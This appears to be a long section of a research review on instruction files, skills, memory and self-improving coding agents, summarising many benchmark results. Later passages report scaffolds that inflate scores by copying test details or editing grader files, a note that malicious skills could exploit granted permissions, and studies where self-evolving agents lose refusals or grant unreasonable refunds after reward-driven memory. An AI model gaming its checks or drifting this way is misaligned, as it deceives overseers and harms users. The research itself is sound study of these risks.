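Developers often change the format or placement of instructions to improve compliance, but the evidence supports few general rules for doing this. Eliav wrote the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-instruction compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

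The effect of order within a list is just as inconsistent. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 20 requirements for marketing emails, internal memos and similar texts. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early requirements more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later ones more often. Nearly all of them did noticeably worse with more than 15 requirements. The kind of requirement mattered at least as much as its position. For example, one Llama model followed a rule to put the body text into dashed lists 99% of the time, while a DeepSeek model followed it 7% of the time.

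Rewriting the whole list seems to help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related rules, merge duplicates and add a note on which rule takes priority in a conflict. For prompts of 8 to 20 rules, this raised the share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 points and Gemini's share by about 3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet. The rewrite takes one model call, and developers can reuse the result. It can't make incompatible rules compatible, and GPT-5-mini still broke about two-thirds of the rules in the longest prompts.

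### When directives conflict

AI companies try to settle some conflicts by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. In the standard version, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results. If a system prompt forbids a certain word and the user asks for it, the model should refuse to write it.

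In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested how reliably current models follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The 32 model configurations did so in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases. The average was 84.6% when the system prompt conflicted with the user, but only 69.6% when the user's request conflicted with text in a tool result. A model that did well on one kind of conflict did not always do well on the other. In conflicts between the system prompt and the user, models were worst at following restrictions on which tools to call, which is a serious weakness in an agent.

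Some models hardly rank instructions by source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the source made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user, and its internal signals already indicated which instruction it would follow. Altering those signals raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The researchers tried this on only one model and four conflicts, so it's unclear how far the result generalises.

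Ranking messages does not help when two conflicting directives are in the same message, as in the indentation example. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this case on 14 open-weight models, changing only where each instruction appeared. Among replies that followed one of the two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

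This is awkward for Codex, which joins files with the more specific one last. In one test, a system message contained an operator's policy and then a repository's configuration, and the models obeyed the later line only 11% to 36% of the time. The operator label may partly explain this, and Laddha and colleagues did not test the GPT-5 models that normally run in Codex, which may treat later text differently. Still, a developer who wants a subfolder's rule to prevail is better off deleting or narrowing the general rule than relying on order. Stating priorities explicitly is not fully reliable either, because all 14 models followed even a two-level ranking in less than 95% of usable replies.

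The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged. A user who receives code with four-space indentation usually gets no sign that another file specified two.

McMillan tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction in one file when a second file contradicted it. The instruction, in CLAUDE.md, was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which was described as a requirement of an internal audit system. In some sessions, an imported AGENTS.md included a ban on ordinary comments inside functions. The agent added the marker to 63.7% of functions without the contradiction and 64.1% with it, so the contradiction made no detectable difference. This may be because the marker was a concrete requirement with a stated purpose, while the ban was a general preference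 about style. McMillan did not test this explanation, and two equally specific rules might well interfere with each other.

The same study of 1,650 sessions found that neither the file's length nor the rule's position in it had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line file. This is consistent with the counting studies, because McMillan measured compliance with one simple rule and padded the file with material on other topics. An agent could keep following that rule while breaking more and more of the others.

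The task and how much the agent had already written did matter. Compliance was 71% when the agent built an analytics dashboard and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. On average, each further function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%, though the decline was uneven. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. If one confirms it, a short trial of an instruction file will overstate how well an agent follows the file in long sessions.

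### Whether instruction files improve the work

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files improve the results of coding agents, using Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with four models in all. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular Python projects, and built a second benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file, with a model-generated file and, in the second benchmark, with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

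Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new benchmark, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant compared with using no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The effect on cost is clearer. Generated files raised the cost of model calls by 20% and 23% on the two benchmarks. With the developers' files, the average cost of a task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2.

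*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July with newer models and three repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. The agents attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, and with a set of topic files to open when needed, similar to skills.

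| Condition | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri's experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Khatri estimates that a design of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point one reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The result is more convincing alongside the larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which also found no clear gain. Both studies used only Python projects, which models know well from training, so the files might help more with obscure languages or tools.

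In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents generally followed the files' instructions, so disobedience does not explain the lack of improvement. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the higher costs. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, perhaps because the additional requirements made the tasks harder.

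An agent may follow an instruction file and do no better because the file repeats what the agent would find anyway. Many of these files include an overview of the codebase, as agent developers recommend, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for and reread instruction files that were already in its context.

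Another reason is that missing facts may not cause the failures. Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent had found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. A general guide to the project would not have fixed either mistake. Adding the real AGENTS.md to two such tasks never turned consistent failure into a pass.

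A file can still save time when it contains a fact that would take the agent a long time to discover. One repository's AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per run with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. These figures come from only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving.

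Success rates can also fail to measure whether a directive achieved its purpose. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code added the "// @tracked" marker to none of 524 functions when it had no instruction file, and to roughly two-thirds when it had one. A company that needs the marker for its audits would care about that difference, but a test suite that checks only whether the code works would give both versions the same score.

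## Skills: procedures loaded on demand

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md takes up context in every session, even when most of it is irrelevant to the task. A skill keeps longer instructions out of the context until an agent needs them. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains how to do one kind of task, and the same folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

### How skills differ from tools, prompts and retrieved documents

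Suppose an office often has an agent fill in PDF forms. A tool might be a function that lists the form fields in a PDF. A prompt is a request the user writes for a single occasion, such as "Fill in this form for Ms Lee". A retrieved document might be a page about PDF forms that a search program added to the context because it resembled the request. A skill would supply the procedure: run a certain script to list the fields, match them to the client's record, leave the signature blank and check that the saved file opens.

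Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *SkillsBench*, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on skills. They define a skill as something reusable that contains a procedure, not only facts, and can include executable code. They accept that the boundary is blurred, since an answer on a programming forum can mix facts with steps.

A rule such as "Never sign a form on a client's behalf" should be a directive rather than part of a skill, because it would have no effect in a run that never loads the skill.

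### How the format works

Anthropic introduced its format for skills in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains it with a skill that Claude uses for PDFs:

1. When a session starts, the scaffold puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt.
2. The user asks for a completed form. The model outputs a tool call to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, and the whole file enters the context.
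3. SKILL.md refers to two more files, forms.md and reference.md. The model requests forms.md, which covers filling in forms, and leaves the other unread.
4. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts form fields. The agent can run it without loading the code into the context.

Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. The model loads a skill through an ordinary tool call, and before that call it has only the skill's name and description. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows up to 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Its example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." An experimental field lists tools that the skill may use without further approval, so installing a skill can change an agent's permissions as well as its instructions. A malicious skill could exploit both.

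### The token cost of 100 skills

The specification estimates about 100 tokens for each name and description. Li and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens across 767,425 public skills. The following calculation is for an agent that has 100 such skills and needs one of them.

| | Load everything | Load on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | Included in the files | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
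| Main files | 100 × 1,200 = 120,000 | 1 × 1,200 = 1,200 |
| Total tokens | 120,000 | 11,200 |
| Share of a 200,000-token window | 60% | 5.6% |

Loading on demand would use more tokens only if the agent opened at least 92 of the 100 skills. The difference recurs with every model call. Over 50 calls, the model would process 6 million tokens of skills if all of them were loaded at the start and 560,000 if they were loaded on demand, before any savings from caching.

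The median understates how many tokens it would take to load every skill, because a few skills are very long. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports an average of 2,078 tokens for software-engineering skills. A hundred skills of that length would by themselves overflow a 200,000-token context window.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, measured the difference at Workday, a business software company. They put a random code in the body of each skill, and the agent had to return the code from the skill that matched a request. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B used 14,875 tokens per task and succeeded 13% of the time when the scaffold loaded everything. When the scaffold loaded skills on demand, the model used 2,719 tokens and succeeded 72% of the time, so the extra text also made the right skill harder to find. On-demand loading needs another model call,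 which raised the average time for the smaller Qwen3-8B from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds. The tests used small models and artificial skills of about 300 tokens each, and loading everything worked better in one of the other comparisons.

### What SkillsBench found

Li and colleagues selected 87 tasks from 400 proposals, in fields that include natural science, finance, security and office work. Each task comes with curated skills, which a person chose for it. Fixed tests determine whether the agent passes. The task wording never mentions the skills. The researchers ran every task three times with the skills and three times without in each of 18 configurations, for a total of 9,396 runs.

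Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, both running in the open-source scaffold OpenHands. Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, g = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ is the rate with them. The average normalised gain is 25.5%, so skills closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

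Skills helped most with natural science (28.8 points) and much less with software engineering (11.6) or mathematics and operations research (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest this is because models have already learned the usual procedures in fields that are common in their training data. On a flood-risk task, agents without skills improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of attempts. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls to apply it, they passed 68.5%.

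Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, offer a different explanation of why skills help. They had a judge model compare runs with and without skills, and it attributed 65.7% of the skills' effects to "procedural anchoring", such as a reliable order of steps or a plan for checking the work. It attributed only 4.5% to knowledge the agent had lacked. However, these skills were summaries of agents' own earlier runs, so they could contain little that agents couldn't find themselves. Skills written by a hydrologist or an accountant may well supply more missing knowledge.

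The benefit also depends on the scaffold. Li and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds each.

| Model | Scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Runs that opened a task's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 54.0% |
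| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 74.3% |

The choice of scaffold made a difference of eight points for both Gemini and Opus with skills, but only about two points for Gemini and one for Opus without them. Gemini opened skills much less often in OpenHands, which could explain why it benefited less there. Its OpenHands runs that opened a skill passed 68.7% of the time, which implies that the others passed about 34% of the time, roughly the rate without skills. This doesn't explain the result for Opus, which opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands but still benefited less.

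### When skills make results worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was lower with skills. Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs on these tasks and found three recurring causes. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, as in a task on adaptive cruise control. Some replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default. Others required a specialised framework that the agent couldn't debug when it failed.

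The declines on individual tasks are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest decline, 7.4 points, means four fewer passes. Some of the 13 tasks probably got worse by chance.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that skills can do harm. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with a skill, without one, and with similar skills from public sites. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or a different one. In 86 of these, the agent left out something the task required or implemented it wrongly, usually while using a skill that looked relevant. In another 182 cases, both runs passed, but one skill more than doubled the tokens or the time. This happened most often because the agent checked its work excessively, treating a skill's list of suggested tests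 as compulsory. Because the researchers searched for harmful cases, their counts show how skills fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Following a skill only partly may be worse than having no skill. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored from 0 to 1 how closely agents followed skills. Agents that opened the right skill but scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than the same model did without skills. Han and colleagues suggest that such an agent commits to a prescribed tool or format but doesn't carry it through. The best configuration scored only 0.613 overall.

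Li and colleagues recommend using few skills and keeping them short. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of below-average length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the longest, most exhaustive documentation raised them by only 0.7. The advice is plausible because compliance falls as instructions accumulate, but these figures support it only weakly. They compare different tasks rather than longer and shorter skills for the same task, and only five tasks had the exhaustive documentation.

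### Skills that agents write before a task

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills. All three configurations scored lower than they did with no skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.1 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11.3 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5.

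An audit of a few runs suggested several causes. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the agent had produced an answer. Some skills also contained confident mistakes. One gave millimetres as the definite unit of a 3D scan, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the tests to accept that interpretation too, so this example is not a clear-cut mistake. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact page elements the tests would check, which made it an answer key rather than a reusable procedure.

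In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never opened or mentioned the skills in 10 of the 12 audited runs. This can't explain why the scores fell, because an unopened skill should leave the result about the same. Writing the skills didn't take time away from the task either, since the agents in these two scaffolds had written them beforehand. Much of the 11-point deficit there remains unexplained. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents that improve their skills over many tasks, because the agents that wrote the skills had no earlier successes to draw on.

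### From curated skills to a public library

Users can now choose from a large and growing number of skills. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 later that spring. The larger figure includes some duplicates, because the team removed repeats only within each source. Counts for a single marketplace, skills.sh, suggest slower but still rapid growth. *Agent Skills* (2026) found 40,285 skills there on 5 February, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) put the number above 90,000 in May. Companies have also begun to publish official skills for their own products. *@skills* (2026) counted 138 from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google in July.

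Most of these skills are worse than the ones in SkillsBench. On Li and colleagues' 12-point quality scale, public skills average 6.2 and the benchmark's skills average 10.1. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, therefore tested agents that had to rely on a public library. They collected 34,198 skills and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

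| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, to load or not | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills found by searching the library, with the curated skills added to it | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills found by searching the library, without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
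| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Each pass rate comes from 252 runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the overall decline is much larger. Opus gained 20 points when it had to load the curated skills, but only 3 when it had to rely on skills it found in the public library. Qwen did slightly worse with the skills it found there than with no skills.

### Selection, retrieval and adaptation

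Liu and colleagues distinguish three problems: selecting useful skills from those available, retrieving them from a large library, and adapting general skills to a specific task.

Selection accounts for most of the loss for Opus. Its pass rate fell by 4.2 points when loading became optional, and by another 7.7 when Liu and colleagues added distracting skills. It loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs when no other skills were available, and in 31% when there were distractors. Li and colleagues had concluded that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, but they counted a run as successful at finding skills if it opened any one of the task's skills, even though a task with three skills may need all of them.

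The distractors had this effect in sets of only five skills, which suggests that how similar the skills are matters at least as much as how many there are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested this directly. With 20 clearly different skills, the model always selected the right one, but adding one close competitor for each skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%. The number of skills still matters in larger libraries. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which selection stayed accurate with 16 to 64 skills, declined at around 128 and dropped sharply at 256.

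Selection errors don't always lead to failure. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the set of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents wasted tokens by opening many irrelevant skills, but they often opened the right one too, and related skills sometimes helped. Han and colleagues found that the usual error in larger libraries is to open no skill at all, which leaves the agent with no benefit from the library.

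Opus's score fell another 3.4 points when it had to search for skills. The agent could refine its search after reading earlier results, but even the best method put only 65.5% of the curated skills among its top five results. A single search based on the task description found 47.0%, and repeated keyword searches found 26.6%. Skill descriptions often use different words from the task, which partly explains why searching by meaning worked so much better than searching by keyword.

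When Liu and colleagues removed the curated skills from the library, the pass rate fell by 1.7 points for Opus, 7.0 for Qwen and 13.7 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. Qwen and Kimi ended up slightly below their scores without any skills. The small drop for Opus understates the problem of adaptation, because Opus was already making little use of the curated skills. After they were removed, Opus opened a skill in only 16% of runs, compared with 55% for Qwen and 38% for Kimi, so it may have avoided a larger drop by ignoring unhelpful skills.

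Rewriting the retrieved skills can recover some of the loss. Liu and colleagues had the agent attempt the task, note which parts of the skills had helped, and combine those parts into new skills for a second attempt. This raised Opus from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included the curated skills, but made little difference when it didn't (38.4% before and 37.9% after). Apparently, rewriting can extract useful material from the retrieved skills but can't supply material they lack. It also requires an extra attempt at every task, so it takes much more computation than ordinary retrieval.

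### Do the curated skills give away the answers?

Liu and colleagues argue that the SkillsBench skills fit their tasks so closely that they nearly spell out the solutions. In their example, the agent has to find the flooding days at a set of measuring stations. The three skills for this task contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the exact web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

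To guard against this, Li and colleagues barred skills from containing a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact solution commands, and used an automated check to look for violations. These rules keep the answer itself out of a skill, but a skill can meet all of them and still fit only a handful of tasks. They report that some of the most helpful skills specify the exact file format or mathematical property that the tests check. Task selection also favours skills, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore overestimates the benefit of an ordinary skill on an ordinary task.

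But the close fit between skills and tasks makes SkillsBench a fairly realistic test for an organization that repeats the same work. A water authority that produces the same flood report every month, for example, would sensibly write down where the thresholds are and how to count the days. SkillsBench is a poor guide for someone who installs a few hundred public skills and hopes that one will suit the next task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark with no curated skills, searching the public library raised Opus's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, about as small a gain as on SkillsBench without the curated skills.

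Newer models may be better at finding and adapting skills. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to compare curated skills with an installed library on 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each in four scaffolds. By November 2026, they had published the design but no results.

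## Knowledge, memory and layers that agents write for themselves

A skill supplies a procedure, but an agent also needs facts that are not in its model's weights, such as a shop's current refund policy or why last week's repair failed. These belong in the knowledge layer, which can hold documents people wrote, notes an agent keeps between sessions, and lessons from past attempts. Agents write many of these notes and lessons themselves, and some now also rewrite their own skills and code.

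### Retrieving a document

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether the shop takes back opened headphones. The shop's policies are too long to include in every prompt, so the scaffold searches them:

1. In advance, a program splits the documents into passages. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
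2. When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector q.
3. The program scores each passage vector d by the cosine of the angle between the two, q·d / (|q||d|), and selects the few passages with the highest scores.
4. The program adds these passages to the context along with the question, and the model generates an answer.

The score measures how closely a text resembles the question, not whether the text is true, so a refund policy from 2023 scores as high as the policy that replaced it. Unless the program also checks dates, the model may receive both versions or only the old one.

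### Writing a memory

When an agent has its own memory, the system writes entries as well as retrieving them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. After a task, the scaffold has a record of the run, τ, and some feedback on it, r. A model condenses the two into a short entry E, and a program adds the entry to the memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}, which is the only part of the system that changes between tasks. When a new task x arrives, the program retrieves the relevant entries M(x), and the model receives [x; M(x)] instead of x alone.

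The runs that a scaffold saves affect how the agent acts later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested one common design for safety problems. In this design, the agent saves runs that received good feedback and later retrieves them by similarity. A run that succeeded through luck or a bad shortcut then becomes an example for the agent to copy.

If an agent stores a fact in a note, such as a supplier's move to Leeds, the fact affects only the calls in which the scaffold retrieves the note. Fine-tuning on the same fact changes weights that the model uses for every output, including unrelated ones. A person can also read the note, correct it, delete it or give it to a different model, none of which is easy with weights. But deleting the note doesn't fully remove the fact if the agent has already copied it into later notes. A stored fact also takes up context each time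 the agent uses it, unlike a learned one.

### From Voyager's programs to playbooks

Voyager, the Minecraft system from 2023, stored what it learned as programs. *SoK*, a review of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that one part of the system proposed increasingly complex tasks. When the agent passed the system's own check on a new task, its solution became a candidate for the library of programs.

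Newer methods often store advice in words. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "playbook" of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. An entry might warn that a certain interface returns only one page of results at a time. A model acts as a generator that attempts the task, a reflector that extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator that turns the lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

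"Agentic Context Engineering" describes a method in which a language model, called the reflector, draws lessons from an agent's attempts at tasks. These lessons are added to a playbook that the agent reads during later tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email, a ReAct agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one built from training tasks. The method does not test each revision before keeping it, so the playbook's quality depends on the reflector's judgement and the feedback it receives.

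The merging step addresses a problem that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites the whole memory after every task. At step 60 of one AppWorld run, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory at all. Compaction carries a similar risk within a single session, but information lost from the memory also affects every later task.

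The procedure for revising a playbook can also change. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats the generate, reflect and curate routine as one of many possible procedures and searches for better ones. It reports exceeding the earlier method's training accuracy with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

### Skills revised against tests

When a run fails, a skill's author needs to know whether an instruction was wrong or the agent ignored a good one. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillPlumber, a system for telling these cases apart. After each failed run, a judge model labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not covered, meaning that the situation it addresses never arose. The judge does not see whether the run passed. A second agent, which keeps its notes across revisions for a task, uses the labels to diagnose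 the failure, edits the skill and records what it expects the edit to change. A fresh agent then tries the task with the new skill.

In one example, a skill tells the agent to settle a total in US dollars. The agent finds that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is needed, and fails. The instruction was correct, so the revision states explicitly that the agent must convert even when all orders share one currency.

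The benchmark's own tests determine whether a revision has succeeded, and revision stops when the tests pass or after five rounds. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 207.

| Model and scaffold | No skill | Skill written before any attempt | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenHands | 73 | 71 | 134 |

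These gains overstate how much the skills improved, because a revised skill also gets more attempts. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with the initial skill and 59 after revision. When Tan and colleagues ran the initial skill five more times, it passed 48 tasks at least once, so extra attempts could account for about half of the increase. They got a cleaner measure of improvement by replaying the final skills three times each on the 52 tasks GPT-5.5 had failed at first. The revised skills passed 22 of these on average, and the initial skills passed 7.

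The system revised and tested each skill on the same task, so the results apply to work that an agent repeats. They don't show that a revised skill would help with a related but different task. The skills did carry over partly to other models. Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks using skills revised with GPT-5.5, compared with 9 using its own initial skills and 26 using skills revised with Opus.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

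A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes on a benchmark instead. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and edits its own Python code to add it, while the underlying model stays fixed.

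A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The score affects how often the system picks a version for further changes. Keeping lower-scoring versions lets the search get past temporary setbacks. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents had added finer editing tools, repeated attempts and a step in which a model chooses among solutions. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain on the 50 tasks probably came from selecting the agent that happened to do best on them. The improvements also helped a model that the search had not used. With Claude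 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine still relied on a fixed, human-written procedure for turning test logs into proposed changes. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers let agents edit that procedure too. The agents built their own performance tracker and a memory of earlier changes. One entry recorded that an agent that predicts conference decisions had begun predicting acceptance for 94% of papers after an over-correction.

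The score for predicting these decisions rose from 0 to 0.71, and the score for designing robot reward functions rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A fairer comparison is a run that started with an established grader of olympiad mathematics and raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%.

*Hyperagents* also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. An improvement procedure developed on paper review and robotics produced a mathematics grader that scored 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure's median result was 0. But when both procedures could keep changing for 200 rounds, the one developed on the earlier tasks finished at 0.64 and the other at 0.61. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiments do not demonstrate self-accelerating improvement.

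Other successors change the search instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which two parent agents pool their code changes and test results.

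### When a higher score hides a loss

An agent's average score can improve even as it stops solving some tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agents produced by four self-improvement methods. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others. In one case, reliability rose by 5.2 points although the agent lost ten tasks that its predecessor had covered. Most of the gains in reliability also came with higher running costs.

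Sometimes a scaffold's score rises without any real improvement. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that evolved to a perfect security score on the tasks used in the search, but the apparent security did not carry over to other tasks. The score was an artifact of accepting changes based on results on those same search tasks. A scaffold can get such a score by writing details of the test tasks into its own text or, if it has write access to the grading files, by editing the grader. *Harmony Harness* therefore makes the grading files read-only and relies on tasks that the system proposing the changes never sees.

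In its main experiments, *Hyperagents* likewise kept its evaluation outside the code that agents could edit. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a further reason to do this. If the rule for accepting changes can also change, even a complete log of accepted changes may not show the drift.

### Safety decline without an attacker

An agent can become less safe through ordinary use, even when no attacker has planted false memories. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then tested it on requests for harmful code. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

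In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply. The researchers also wrote similarly misleading memories for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models followed what had earned high ratings in the past, against the interests of the user or company. They never did so without the memories. Because the memories were designed to mislead, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often the problem would arise in practice.

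Code that agents save for reuse can be unsafe. In 25 tests, agents created or reused a tool unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might work on an ordinary file but let a malicious one overwrite files elsewhere. Automatic changes to a workflow can also make it less safe. Optimising one for coding added three parallel attempts and a step that picked the best, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

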